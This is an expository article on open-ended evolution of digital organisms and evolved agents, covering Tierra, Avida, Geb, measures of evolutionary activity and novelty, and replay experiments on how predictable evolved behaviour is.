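# Open-ended evolution of artificial agents and how far their behaviour can be predicted

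## Evolution inside a computer and what it means to predict it

Digital evolution is the evolution of computer programs. Programs copy themselves, or other software copies them. The copies contain occasional errors, and some versions leave more copies than others. *Open-Ended Evolution*, a report by Taylor, Bedau and colleagues on a 2015 workshop at the University of York, dates the first experiments to the 1950s. Much of the work since has come from artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes in software, machines and chemistry. Engineers now use the same procedure to produce AI agents, programs that take a series of actions on their own to complete a task. How far anyone can predict what such a process will produce depends on how the evolution works and on what "predict" means.

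### How a program evolves

Ofria and Wilke, writing about the evolution platform Avida, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three requirements for evolution: replication, variation and differential fitness. None of them depends on cells or DNA. Fitness here means how fast or how often a variant leaves copies under the conditions of a run, which is one execution of the system from a given starting population.

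In Avida, each "digital organism" is a list of instructions with its own simulated processor. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2013), in *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, describe how it reproduces. The program copies its instructions one at a time into a new region of memory, then splits off the copy as an independent program. Copying errors occasionally replace an instruction with a random one, omit an instruction or insert an extra one. Most of these errors are harmful, but a few are beneficial.

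A made-up example shows how a small error can take over. Suppose a program has 20 instructions, one of which does nothing, and copying each instruction takes one tick of processor time. The program's population doubles every 20 ticks. Then a copying error drops the useless instruction, and the shorter program and its offspring double every 19 ticks. After 380 ticks, the original line has doubled 19 times and the short line 20 times, so the short line has grown only twice as much. After 3,800 ticks, it has grown 2<sup>10</sup>, or about a thousand, times as much. Memory fills up long before then, so new copies have to overwrite old ones, but if both kinds are equally likely to be overwritten, the ratio between them changes at the same rate. A single short program among a thousand long ones draws level in about 3,800 ticks and outnumbers them roughly a thousand to one in 7,600. But if another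 program happens to overwrite the first short copy before it reproduces, the long version carries on and the run goes differently.

Nobody told the programs in this example to become shorter. Because the experimenter writes the rules but does not arrange the result, *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, another study with digital organisms, treats such work as actual evolution on an artificial substrate rather than a simulation of evolution.

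### Selection by score and selection by competition

In the example, selection comes from competition for processor time and memory. Tierra, a system of self-copying programs from the early 1990s, relied on that competition alone. The other way to select programs is to score them. An engineer who wants a walking robot can test a hundred control programs, measure how far each one makes the robot walk, copy the best ten with random changes, and repeat. With this method, the programs don't need to be able to copy themselves.

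Avida falls between the two. Its programs copy themselves, but the researcher can give extra processor time to any program that completes a chosen task, such as adding two numbers, and the extra time lets that program copy itself faster. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, calls a process extrinsic when hard-coded machinery imposes it from outside, and intrinsic when the evolving system itself carries it out. Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, point out that some designers merely rename "increasing a score" as "accumulating energy", which can hide whether a process is extrinsic or intrinsic.

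The difference affects how long evolution continues. Taylor argues that if individuals do not affect one another and the score never changes, the population climbs to a point that no available mutation can improve on and stays there. Competition can keep changing which traits are favoured. In Avida experiments with parasites, which steal processor time from their hosts, hosts that resist infection spread, and this then favours parasites that can infect them. Many authors have concluded that an explicit score rules out endless innovation. Banzhaf and colleagues disagree, I think with good reason. If a score rewards gathering food and all individuals draw on the same food, the value of a behaviour still depends on the neighbours.

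### Open-ended evolution, and why its definition is in dispute

Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new kinds of organism or behaviour. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) traces the phrase to 1990s papers by Kristian Lindgren and by Thomas Ray, the author of Tierra. Life on Earth is the standard example, but a precise definition has proved hard to find.

Banzhaf and colleagues sorted earlier definitions into four families: perpetual novelty, unbounded evolution, continual growth of complexity, and open-endedness as the essence of life. Each relies on a word that is hard to define. Novelty alone is too weak a criterion. If selection favours longer strings of ones and zeros, the strings will lengthen forever and every new length will be a new adaptive trait, but hardly anyone would call that inventive. Requiring complexity to grow could exclude a system that keeps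 producing innovations without its members becoming more complicated.

One fix is to require that the novelty be "interesting". Packard, Bedau and colleagues use the word in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) but concede that it is vague and subjective. They also note that researchers can gather statistics only on kinds of things they specified in advance, although the aim is to detect kinds that nobody specified. Other definitions try to avoid the word. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (2016) uses a test from the mathematics of dynamical systems, in which a system must go longer without repeating itself than an equivalent isolated system would and must follow paths that no isolated system follows. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) relies instead on an observer's judgement of novelty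 and learnability.

Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, report considerable agreement on the outward signs of open-ended evolution, chiefly continuing adaptive novelty and growing complexity, but less on what produces them. There is still no agreed test for it, and in June 2026 *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* found no rigorous definition in the literature.

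### Three levels of novelty

The proposal of Banzhaf and colleagues is useful for thinking about prediction because it makes novelty relative to a model, meaning an observer's description of the system. Behind the model stands a meta-model, the stock of concepts from which the observer builds it, much as the key of a map lists the symbols that the map may use. Novelty then comes at three levels:

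- Variation fits the existing model. A finch's beak gets longer, or a simulated creature grows limbs of a new length.
- Innovation forces a change in the model but needs no new concepts. A new species enters an ecosystem, or legged walking appears among simulated creatures that had only slithered.
- Emergence forces a change in the concepts themselves. Single cells join into a many-celled body, or flight appears where the observer had thought only about movement on land.

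Taylor offers the examples with simulated creatures as possible cases, since the label depends on the model. An observer whose description already included flight would see only variation. Stepney (2025) notes in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* that later work renamed the third level "transformation".

On this account, a system is open-ended if it can continually produce innovation or emergence. Variation does not count, because it only explores a space the observer has already mapped. Taylor also counts adaptive variation, because the mapped space may be so large that evolution could not visit all its useful points within the lifetime of the universe.

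The stricter standard is hard to meet on a finite computer. If *m* things at each level combine into one thing at the next, an object at level *k* contains *m*<sup>*k*</sup> basic parts. When *m* is ten, a single object at level six contains a million basic parts, so memory soon runs out. Banzhaf and colleagues therefore conjecture that no finite discrete system is open-ended in theory. They call a system "effectively" open-ended if it still has room for new kinds of things, and only this weaker property can be tested by experiment.

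### Five questions in one word

A forecast written in terms of a model can assign probabilities only to outcomes the model has categories for, such as a longer beak. Novelty outside those categories is just one of at least five things people have in mind when they ask whether evolution is predictable.

*Repeatability* concerns whether runs that start the same way also end the same way. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made this question famous by imagining replaying the tape of life, which he expected to give a totally different result. The answer can depend on how long the runs last. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* observes that populations that converge on the same nearby solution over a short period will not necessarily reach the same solution, or the best one, over a long period.

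*Continuing novelty* concerns whether a single run keeps producing new kinds. This is separate from repeatability, because two runs could produce the same endless series of new kinds, or each could stop early at a different point.

*Transfer* concerns whether behaviour seen in a test holds outside it. An engineer can compare an ordinary program's behaviour with its design, but for an evolved program may have only the score and a record of what it did during the test. A robot controller that walks well on a flat simulated floor may have a general way of walking or a trick that works only on flat floors, and the engineer cannot tell which from the score.

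*Forecast error* is the gap between what a particular observer expects and what happens, so it depends as much on the observer as on the system. *Increasing our ability to predict contemporary evolution* separates error caused by real randomness, such as which mutation occurs, from error caused by a lack of data about selection and inheritance. More data reduces only the second kind.

*Decidability* concerns whether some procedure, guaranteed to finish, can settle in every case whether an outcome will ever occur. Watching a program run can confirm that an outcome occurs, but a million steps without it do not prove that it never will. A deterministic program with finite memory and no outside input must eventually return to an earlier state, after which it can only repeat itself, so for such programs the question is decidable in principle. This rarely helps in practice, because even 300 bits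 of memory allow 2<sup>300</sup> states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### How the answers come apart

Rule 30, a tiny program that the physicist Stephen Wolfram has studied, shows that a process can be perfectly repeatable and still hard to forecast. It starts with a row of white cells and one black cell in the middle. The colour of each cell in the next row depends on the three cells above it. If the left one is white, the new cell is black when either of the other two is black; if the left one is black, the new cell is black only when both others are white. The rule involves no randomness, so every run is identical. Yet the middle column begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continues with no evident pattern. Finding the *n*th cell by direct simulation takes on the order of *n*<sup>2</sup> cell updates. In *Announcing the Rule 30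 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered money for determining whether a shortcut could find it in fewer than about *n* steps. Someone who knows the rule and has time to run it can predict the column without error, but someone who sees only the column may do little better than guess.

Evolving programs can behave in the same way as Rule 30, which does not itself evolve. Computers usually generate "random" mutations with a formula that starts from a number called a seed. In NEAT-Python, a software library for evolving neural networks, fixing the seed makes every run identical, provided the scoring is also deterministic. This lets the developer repeat a run exactly, but it does not reveal the result before the first run. Getting the same result again with the same seed also doesn't show that the result was likely, because another seed might lead to a different one.

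Even when selection is deterministic, evolution can be chaotic, with tiny differences growing until long-term forecasts fail. *Chaos and Unpredictability in Evolution* (2013), a mathematical study, found that such chaos is common when many traits affect survival and reproduction together. *Efficient Simulations of Individual Based Models for Adaptive Dynamics* (2016) describes two simulated populations with the same starting conditions and mutation rates that eventually took completely different paths because their small mutations differed. When the underlying dynamics were cyclic instead of chaotic, the simulations stayed predictable.

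Conversely, an evolving system can have a well-known spread of outcomes but poor repeatability. *Quantitative systems-based prediction of antimicrobial resistance evolution* uses the example of a deck of cards. The odds of each draw are known exactly, so an observer can forecast the pattern of many draws, although the next card may well differ from the last.

### Monitoring and steering

Monitoring means noticing what an agent does, whereas steering means choosing what evolves, whether by setting a score, rationing resources or deciding which agents may reproduce. *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world whose inhabitants run on language models, keeps monitoring apart from steering by using a separate AI system that reads the logs and sends nothing back into the world. By contrast, the judgements of many automated evaluators guide what the system explores next. A monitor becomes part of selection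 as soon as someone uses its reports to decide which agents to copy.

For monitoring, forecast error matters most, because an observer who cannot say what normal behaviour looks like will miss odd behaviour or raise constant false alarms. Continuing novelty also matters, because it makes a fixed checklist go out of date. Stepney concludes that tools for analysing open-ended systems must themselves be open to change. Repeatability matters less, since an observer can monitor a run that will never happen again.

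A developer can use a score to steer evolution towards a chosen outcome only if runs under that score tend to end alike and the behaviour it rewards persists outside the test. If evolution keeps producing novelty, that outcome will last only for a limited time. Decidability matters when the developer wants a guarantee that a harmful behaviour will never appear. Monitoring can detect the behaviour when it appears but cannot establish that it never will. If a run has a fixed seed, no outside input and a set number of steps, the developer can find out whether the behaviour appears by running it to the end in isolation, but the result holds only for that run.

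## Tierra, Geb and the statistics of continuing novelty

Thomas Ray, a tropical ecologist at the University of Delaware, wrote Tierra to find out whether self-copying programs would diversify as species do in a rainforest. Its first run, on the night of 3 January 1990, surprised him. Other researchers then needed a way to tell whether a system like Tierra was still producing new adaptations or only changing at random.

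### How Tierra works

Random changes nearly always break ordinary machine code. As Ray recalls in *How I created life in a virtual universe* (1993), several artificial-life researchers warned him in 1989 that mutation would give him nothing but junk. He responded by designing a simulated computer with a more forgiving machine language (*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray 1991). The language has 32 instructions of five bits each, so every five-bit pattern is a valid instruction. Programs find places in memory by matching patterns instead of using numbered addresses. A jump followed by the pattern 0001, for example, sends execution to the nearest 1110, its complement. The search runs outwards in both directions and does not stop at the edge of the program.

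A run begins with a single program, the ancestor, which is 80 instructions long and sits in a memory with room for 60,000.

1. The ancestor locates the markers at its own beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and reserves an empty block of that size.
2. It calls its copying routine, which copies the program into the block one instruction at a time. The copy then becomes an independent program with its own simulated processor. The first round takes 839 steps and each later round 813.
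3. All the programs take turns to run. A program can write only in its own block and the block it has reserved, but it can read and execute code anywhere.
4. Once programs fill 80 per cent of memory, a routine called the reaper starts removing them from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom and errors move a program up, so old and faulty programs tend to go first.

Copying flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly 3 to 8 per cent of the ancestor's copies contain an error. Bits anywhere in memory also flip, but at a lower rate, and instructions occasionally misfire, for instance by adding two instead of one.

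### Parasites, resistant hosts and cheats

Ray gave the ancestor only the ability to copy itself. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, and one route he traced to them requires flipping only a single bit. The ancestor's copying routine starts with the marker 1100. One flip turns this into 1110, which marks the end of the program, so the altered program calculates its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and copies only the first 45.

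The short offspring has no copying routine. When it calls for one, the search runs past the end of its own code, and if a full-length program lies within a few hundred instructions, the short program finds that neighbour's routine and uses it to copy itself. This does not damage the host directly, but the host must compete for memory with a smaller and faster program. If such parasites become too common, most of them are out of reach of any host. Their calls fail, the errors move them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover.

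Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and then its line died out. He did not establish how the resistance worked. A 51-instruction descendant of the parasite overcame the resistance, although 14 other parasites of the same length could not.

Other hosts, which Ray called hyper-parasites, had a stronger defence and drove the parasites extinct. A normal copying routine returns control to the program that called it. A hyper-parasite's routine instead jumps into the hyper-parasite's reproduction loop and loads the hyper-parasite's location and length into the caller's processor. A parasite that calls this routine copies itself once and from then on copies the hyper-parasite.

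The remaining programs were closely related. "Social" programs of 61 instructions evolved among them and could reproduce only in groups, because each relied on a jump that passed through its neighbour. Cheats of 27 instructions then appeared between the social programs, caught the jump, and used the captured processor to copy themselves.

Ray had expected to spend years redesigning the system before anything interesting happened. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, Tierra produced complex ecologies the first time it ran without crashing. Ray was surprised again when the programs kept evolving after he switched mutation off. Parasites copied code inexactly and moved pieces of it between programs, which produced new variants.

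Ray failed to forecast parasites, but they came back in run after run, so anyone who had watched a few runs could have predicted them. The timing of later changes was much less regular. In each of several long runs that favoured neither small nor large programs, those 80 to 89 instructions long dominated at first, and programs of about 400 to 800 instructions then replaced them within one or two million executed instructions. The initial period varied eightfold, from 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions.

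### Why the innovations stayed alike

In Tierra's longest runs, quiet periods alternated with bursts of change, but the changes were of few kinds. Ray (1996), in *Resulting Evolutions*, sorts them into "ecological solutions", which involve interactions between programs, and "optimizations", which make a single program copy itself faster. Taylor, in *Creativity in Evolution*, argues that the programs could interact in too few ways for anything fundamentally new to appear, even within these two classes.

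Tierra's design supports this argument. Tierran programs can read or execute each other's code and compete for memory and processor time, but their environment contains little else to detect or use. Memory is uniform, and the system divides processor time fairly evenly. The rules that turn code into behaviour are part of the simulated computer, so they cannot evolve.

One of Ray's experiments suggests that interactions at least preserve diversity. He started a community with hosts of 20 different lengths and turned evolution off. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest kinds remained. When he repeated the run for a similar time with one kind of parasite added, 16 kinds remained, including the parasite.

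*Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* reports a run in which the programs grew longer but their measured complexity did not increase. Taylor's explanation fits these results, but it is based on comparing designs. A direct test would widen the range of interactions in Tierra and change nothing else.

### Counting what persists

Counting new programs is a poor way to measure innovation because, as Tierra's history shows, most mutants are new and most disappear quickly. In the early 1990s Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed giving each component of an evolving system a counter that rises for as long as the component stays in use. A component may be a gene, a whole program or, in the fossil record, a family of species. They reasoned that components which help their carriers tend to last.

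Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997), in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, defined total and mean activity. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, combined them with diversity and new activity:

- **Activity** of component *i* at time *t*: *a*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) = Σ<sub>*k*≤*t*</sub> Δ<sub>*i*</sub>(*k*), where Δ<sub>*i*</sub>(*k*) is 1 if the component exists at time *k* and 0 if it does not. A component that is absent at time *t* has activity 0.
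- **Diversity**: *D*(*t*) = the number of components present.
- **Total activity**: *A*<sub>cum</sub>(*t*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *a*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*).
- **Mean activity**: *Ā*<sub>cum</sub>(*t*) = *A*<sub>cum</sub>(*t*) / *D*(*t*).
- **New activity**: *A*<sub>new</sub>(*t*) = (1 / *D*(*t*)) × the sum of *a*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) over components whose activity lies between two limits, *a*<sub>0</sub> and *a*<sub>1</sub>.

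The lower limit excludes components that could have lasted that long by luck, and the upper limit excludes old successes. To set them, Bedau and colleagues run a "neutral shadow" beside the real system. Whenever an individual is born or dies in the real run, one is born or dies in the shadow. The mutation rate is the same, but the parent or victim is chosen at random, so a component's usefulness has no effect on how long it lasts in the shadow. They then find the activity level that is equally likely to have come from either run and place the two limits just below and above it.

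An invented population has three components. A is present throughout, B disappears after the second step, and C appears at the third. Nothing in the shadow lasts longer than two steps, so a component counts as new when its activity is exactly 3.

| Step | A | B | C | Diversity | Total activity | Mean activity | New activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
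| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 1.5 |

New activity is positive at step 3, when A passes the threshold, and again at step 5, when C does. B never contributes because it did not outlast the longest-lasting component of the shadow. If the shadow at step 5 holds two components with activities 1 and 2, its total is 3 and its mean is 1.5. Subtracting these leaves a normalised total of 5 and a normalised mean of 2.5, which measure the activity that chance does not account for.

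The long-term trends then determine a run's class. Bedau and colleagues described classes 1, 2 and 3a, and Alastair Channon later added 3b and 3c.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero |
| 2: bounded activity | bounded | positive | bounded |
| 3a: unbounded activity | unbounded | positive | bounded |
| 3b: unbounded activity | bounded | positive | unbounded |
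| 3c: unbounded activity | unbounded | positive | unbounded |

A quantity counts as "unbounded" here only if the highest value it has reached keeps growing at least in proportion to time. One that grew forever, but only as the square root of time, would count as bounded. The definition also refers to the limit of infinite time, while every real run is finite, so assigning a run to a class always requires extrapolation.

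Bedau and colleagues tried the test on Echo, a model by John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate. When the mutation rate was near zero, one genotype persisted, and when it was near one, almost every offspring was new and nothing lasted. Both cases fell into class 1, so a stream of random novelties does not count as adaptation under the test. At intermediate rates, with frequent interactions and a high enough tax on resources, Echo reached class 2, but it never reached class 3.

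The fossil record did, in data covering 7,111 families of organisms and in a separate set of 3,358 marine animal families. The comparison is uneven, however. The fossil data had no shadow, because the researchers took a family's appearance in the record as sufficient evidence that it was well adapted. Recent fossils are also more plentiful than old ones, which may account for some of the growth in diversity.

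### Geb passes the test

In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, Channon (2006) applied the statistics to Geb, a world he had designed without any score. Geb is a 20-by-20 grid whose edges wrap around, and each square holds at most one agent. An agent can reproduce with the agent in front of it, kill that agent, turn either way or move forward. Each agent's neural network selects its actions and takes input from the networks of nearby agents. Each agent inherits a string of bits containing rules for growing its network. The run starts with an agent in every square, and each agent's string is a single 0.

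In every run, the first species to dominate turned constantly in one direction while trying to fight and reproduce. Its members kept each other active through their network signals, and their tight, fast circling made them hard for an attacker to approach. Channon also found "rebels" that responded to these signals by turning to face the circling agents, then held their direction while trying to kill and reproduce. He could say little about later species except that they resembled earlier ones but differed from them. He turned to the statistics because he could no longer follow the behaviour.

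He first had to choose what to count as a component. Much of a bit string has no effect on its agent, so instead of whole strings he counted the growth rules that agents used, ignoring the parts of a rule that often change without consequence. Limits on population and network size bounded diversity, so 3b was the only version of class 3 that Geb could reach.

Channon carried out 20 runs. The typical run he reports lasted six million time steps and included more than 580 million births. Total and mean activity rose much faster than in the shadow, and new activity stayed positive. This put Geb in class 3b and made it the first artificial system to reach class 3 without continuing human intervention. Three runs went differently. In two, the population nearly died out, and in the third a mutation apparently left the only surviving species turning and trying to kill without ever reproducing.

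### Why Channon made the test stricter

Channon's response to passing was to look for faults in the test. He found two.

The shadow starts out like the real population but gradually diverges, and after millions of steps the two hold quite different components. The shadow then no longer shows how long the real components would have lasted under random selection.

The mean can also be misleading. If one of three components in a population lasts forever and the other two are constantly replaced, their activities after 1,000 steps might be 1,000, 2 and 1. The mean is about 334 and still rising, although nothing recent has lasted. The median is 2. Channon therefore required the median to grow without bound as well. It was unclear whether Geb's median did so when measured against the old shadow.

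His new version resets the shadow to match the real population every 1,000 time steps, then lets random selection act until the next comparison. Each component earns a normalised increment:

Δ<sup>N</sup><sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) = Δ<sup>R</sup><sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) − Δ<sup>S</sup><sub>*i*</sub>(*t*)

A component gains a point when it survives in the real run but not in the shadow, loses a point in the opposite case, and gains nothing if it survives in both. For example, a component that survives ten comparisons in the real run but only six of them in the shadow scores 4. It would score 10 if only the real run counted.

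A useless component's score should drift above and below zero equally often. Channon therefore used the most negative score to estimate how high a component could score by chance. No score fell as low as −30, so he counted a component as new when its score first reached +30.

In 20 further runs, typical Geb populations passed this version too, with median activity still climbing after more than eight million time steps. But three runs effectively died out and two stagnated when the only remaining species stopped reproducing, so class 3b describes the usual Geb run, not every run. Channon blames the small world, which has room for only one or two species at a time. In the earlier batch, a few agents brought in from other runs quickly displaced the population that had stopped reproducing, which supports his explanation.

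Channon also considered whether Geb passed only because its bit strings can lengthen forever. If selection in the real run were random too, normalised activity should wander around zero however long the strings became. Stout and Spector, whose work he cites, tried to reach class 3 with deliberately unlifelike systems and failed. Both points make a trivial explanation less likely, although Geb was still the only artificial system of its kind to have passed when Channon wrote.

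### What a high score leaves out

The statistics show that new components keep arriving and that selection keeps them, but not what the components do. A rule that helps an agent avoid attack adds exactly as much activity as one that helps it kill. Channon considers it a significant weakness of Geb that, in practice, its new behaviours become impossible to understand or even identify as the networks grow more complex. Taylor and colleagues report that at the 2015 York workshop he called for evidence of long sequences of evolved behaviours, which nobody had conclusively observed. Someone monitoring Geb could infer from a high score that an old description of the agents was probably out of date, but not how to correct it.

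Another limit is that the components must be chosen beforehand. David Ackley objected at York that this rules out detecting a major transition, in which existing individuals combine into a new kind of individual. Bedau and colleagues had acknowledged the problem in 1998, but argued that a big change at one level should leave traces at others, as the origin of multicellular life would show up in a count of cell types. This argument is reasonable for changes that large, but it doesn't help researchers recognise what has appeared.

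Complexity can grow slowly even when activity continues. In *Maximum Individual Complexity Is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (2019), Channon enlarged the world and the permitted networks. Complexity stayed bounded unless both were enlarged together, and then the complexity of the most complex agents kept increasing, but only with the logarithm of the size. Each doubling in size therefore added about the same amount of complexity, and a thousandfold increase added only about ten times as much as one doubling.

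### Later measures

Simon Hickinbotham's "quantitative non-neutral" measure, which he also presented at York, reduces evolutionary activity to one number calculated from population records. He applied it to Tierra and to Stringmol, a system of interacting strings of code, and used the results to improve both designs. One number makes systems easier to compare, but it gives even less information about what changed than the separate statistics do.

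In *The MODES Toolbox* (2019), Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues instead measure change, novelty, complexity and ecological diversity separately (MODES stands for "measurements of open-ended dynamics in evolving systems"). They first discard individuals whose lineages die out within a chosen interval, because many organisms alive at any moment carry harmful mutations and will soon have no surviving descendants.

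Separating change from novelty is useful because a population that alternates between two successful types scores on change each time it switches, but scores on novelty only the first time each type appears. The toolbox gave the expected results in a standard mathematical model of evolution and in Avida. Users must still decide which features make two individuals different and how to measure complexity, and the toolbox had no measure for major transitions.

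More recent work uses foundation models, large neural networks trained on broad collections of text or images, for part of that decision. The Innovation Engine, a forerunner described in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, evolved pictures and used neural networks to judge which were interesting. A university art exhibition accepted some of the pictures and gave them an award.

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, apply a similar idea to whole simulations. Their system, ASAL, turns successive pictures of a simulation into lists of numbers with an image model. It then compares each picture with all earlier ones. In simplified form:

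novelty at time *t* = 1 − the greatest similarity between the picture at *t* and any earlier picture

A picture's novelty is one minus its similarity to the closest earlier picture, so a similarity of 0.98 gives a novelty of 0.02. ASAL searches for rules that keep this score high. Among simple grid-based worlds, it found some that the researchers considered open-ended in the way Conway's Game of Life is, a set of rules that produces moving and interacting patterns.

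The score doesn't require anyone to list the components in advance, but it measures visual novelty. It has no shadow run and doesn't test whether a new pattern helps anything survive. In Tierra, the score could be low for an important change, because the flipped bit that led to the first parasites would barely alter a picture of memory. It could also be high for a new colour scheme, which could alter the whole picture without changing any program.

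Language models can set the next goal as well as judge the last result. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) uses a language model to assess whether a newly written task for a learning agent is interesting compared with similar earlier tasks. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends ASAL with a second model that proposes what should evolve next, based on the simulation's history. Pursuing one new proposal at a time produced more visual novelty, whereas pursuing the whole sequence made the developments easier to interpret. Both methods depend on a trained model's assessment of what is interesting, which may not cover kinds of behaviour absent from its training data.

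Evolution that selects for a high score from a model can also exploit the model's errors. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled*, evolved images that looked to people like static or abstract patterns but that image-recognition networks identified as familiar objects with more than 99 per cent confidence. A search for novelty can exploit the same kind of error and find images that only the model classes as different. This danger is smaller when a model only analyses the record, as in TerraLingua.

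## Replaying evolution in Avida

Evolutionary activity and the later measures describe a single run, so they don't show whether a second run from the same start would produce the same things. Researchers have studied this repeatability in detail in Avida, where they can start hundreds of runs from identical self-copying programs and keep a full record of each.

Gould expected a replay of life to turn out very differently, but wrote in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life* that nobody could perform the experiment. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris disagreed about the likely result, arguing that natural selection finds the same solutions again and again, since unrelated species have often evolved similar traits. Blount (2017), in the *American Scientist* article *Replaying Evolution*, explains that if accidents decide the outcome, biologists can reconstruct it afterwards but could not have forecast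 it.

Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) point out in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that Gould's thought experiment was two experiments. One restarts evolution from exactly the same state to show how much chance matters, and the other changes something at the start to show how much the outcome depends on the past. In Avida, researchers can test the effect of chance by giving identical ancestors different random mutations, and the effect of the past by starting from different ancestors.

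### One function, 23 routes

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) tested how often populations would evolve a logic function called EQU, short for "equals". EQU compares two strings of ones and zeros and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. For the strings 1100 and 1010, it outputs 1001.

Avida programs have only one logic instruction, nand, which outputs a 0 when both inputs are 1 and a 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five nand operations, more than any other function of one or two inputs. One way to perform it on *A* = 1100 and *B* = 1010 is:

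| Operation | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *A* and *B* | 0111 |
| 2 | *A* and output 1 | 1011 |
| 3 | *B* and output 1 | 1101 |
| 4 | outputs 2 and 3 | 0110 |
| 5 | output 4 and itself | 1001 |

Output 4 is the result of XOR, a simpler function that marks where the strings differ. A program that performs XOR is therefore only one logic operation away from EQU. An EQU program must also read the strings, move them around and output the result, and the shortest one the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions.

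Each run began with 3,600 copies of an ancestor that could reproduce but performed no logic functions. Organisms received extra processor time for performing any of nine logic functions. A function that required *n* nand operations multiplied an organism's reward by 2<sup>*n*</sup>, so the easiest functions doubled it and EQU multiplied it by 32. The researchers did 50 runs that differed only in random seed, each lasting about 16,000 of the ancestor's generations.

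EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 runs, by routes that had little in common. The lineages took between 51 and 721 steps to reach it, counting only generations in which an offspring differed genetically from its parent, although 16 mutations could in principle have been enough. The mutation that completed the function was a substitution in some lineages and an insertion or a deletion in others. The resulting programs were 49 to 356 instructions long. From these results, a forecaster could give roughly even odds that EQU would evolve in another run but could say very little about the program that would perform it.

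The parents of the first EQU programs already performed at least four of the eight simpler functions, and typically seven. But none of the eight was essential, because each was missing from at least one of the 23 parents.

Lenski and colleagues then stopped rewarding one or two of the simpler functions, trying all 36 possible choices with ten runs each. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 runs, or 34 per cent, compared with 46 per cent when all nine functions earned rewards. Chance could account for this difference. EQU evolved at least once under each of the 36 schemes.

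When only EQU earned a reward, it evolved in none of 50 runs, even though these populations produced nearly twice as many different programs. A true success rate of up to about 6 per cent could plausibly give this result, so EQU may still be able to evolve under these conditions. But the result does show that the rewards for simpler functions made a large difference.

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had made their result more likely by choosing a function that organisms could build from simpler, useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this. Their reply is a good one if the question is how complex features can arise. But the 46 per cent figure depends on this particular set of rewards, and someone who knew only that EQU was valuable could not have predicted it.

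The researchers also traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at step 111. The mutation at step 110 had destroyed the ability to perform NAND, one of the easiest functions, and reduced fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had this damaged genome. When the researchers reversed this mutation in the first EQU program, EQU disappeared, so the harmful mutation had been necessary for EQU in that program. In two other populations, a harmful mutation one step before EQU was also necessary. Someone monitoring fitness would have had good reason to ignore the damaged organisms, but their descendants took over the population.

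### Separating adaptation, chance and history

Counting successes works for a function that an organism either performs or does not. For quantities such as fitness or size, researchers use a method that Travisano and colleagues introduced in 1995 with bacteria from Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment. Lenski had started 12 populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor in 1988 and grown them on glucose. After 2,000 generations, Travisano and colleagues used bacteria from each population to start three new ones, and grew all 36 new populations for 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose.

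The design makes it possible to separate three sources of the final result. Bundy, Ofria and Lenski (2021), in *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms*, calculate them as follows:

- **Adaptation** is the average change between ancestors and descendants.
- **Chance** is the spread among descendants of the same ancestor.
- **History** is the additional spread between groups with different ancestors, after subtracting the differences that chance alone would produce.

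Suppose three ancestors have trait values of 1, 2 and 3, and each founds three populations:

| Ancestor | Descendants | Average of descendants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 6, 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 6, 7, 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 7, 8, 9 | 8 |

The ancestors average 2 and the descendants average 7, so adaptation is 5.

Within each group, the values are one below the group's average, equal to it, and one above it. The variance is ((−1)<sup>2</sup> + 0<sup>2</sup> + 1<sup>2</sup>) / 2 = 1, and chance is its square root, also 1.

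The group averages of 6, 7 and 8 have a variance of 1 as well. But averages of three values would differ even if every ancestor were the same, and here that accounts for a variance of 1/3. Subtracting it leaves 2/3, and the square root gives an estimate of about 0.82 for the effect of history.

If each of the three groups had instead ended at 6, 7 and 8, adaptation would still be 5 and chance 1, but history would be 0 because selection would have erased the differences between the ancestors.

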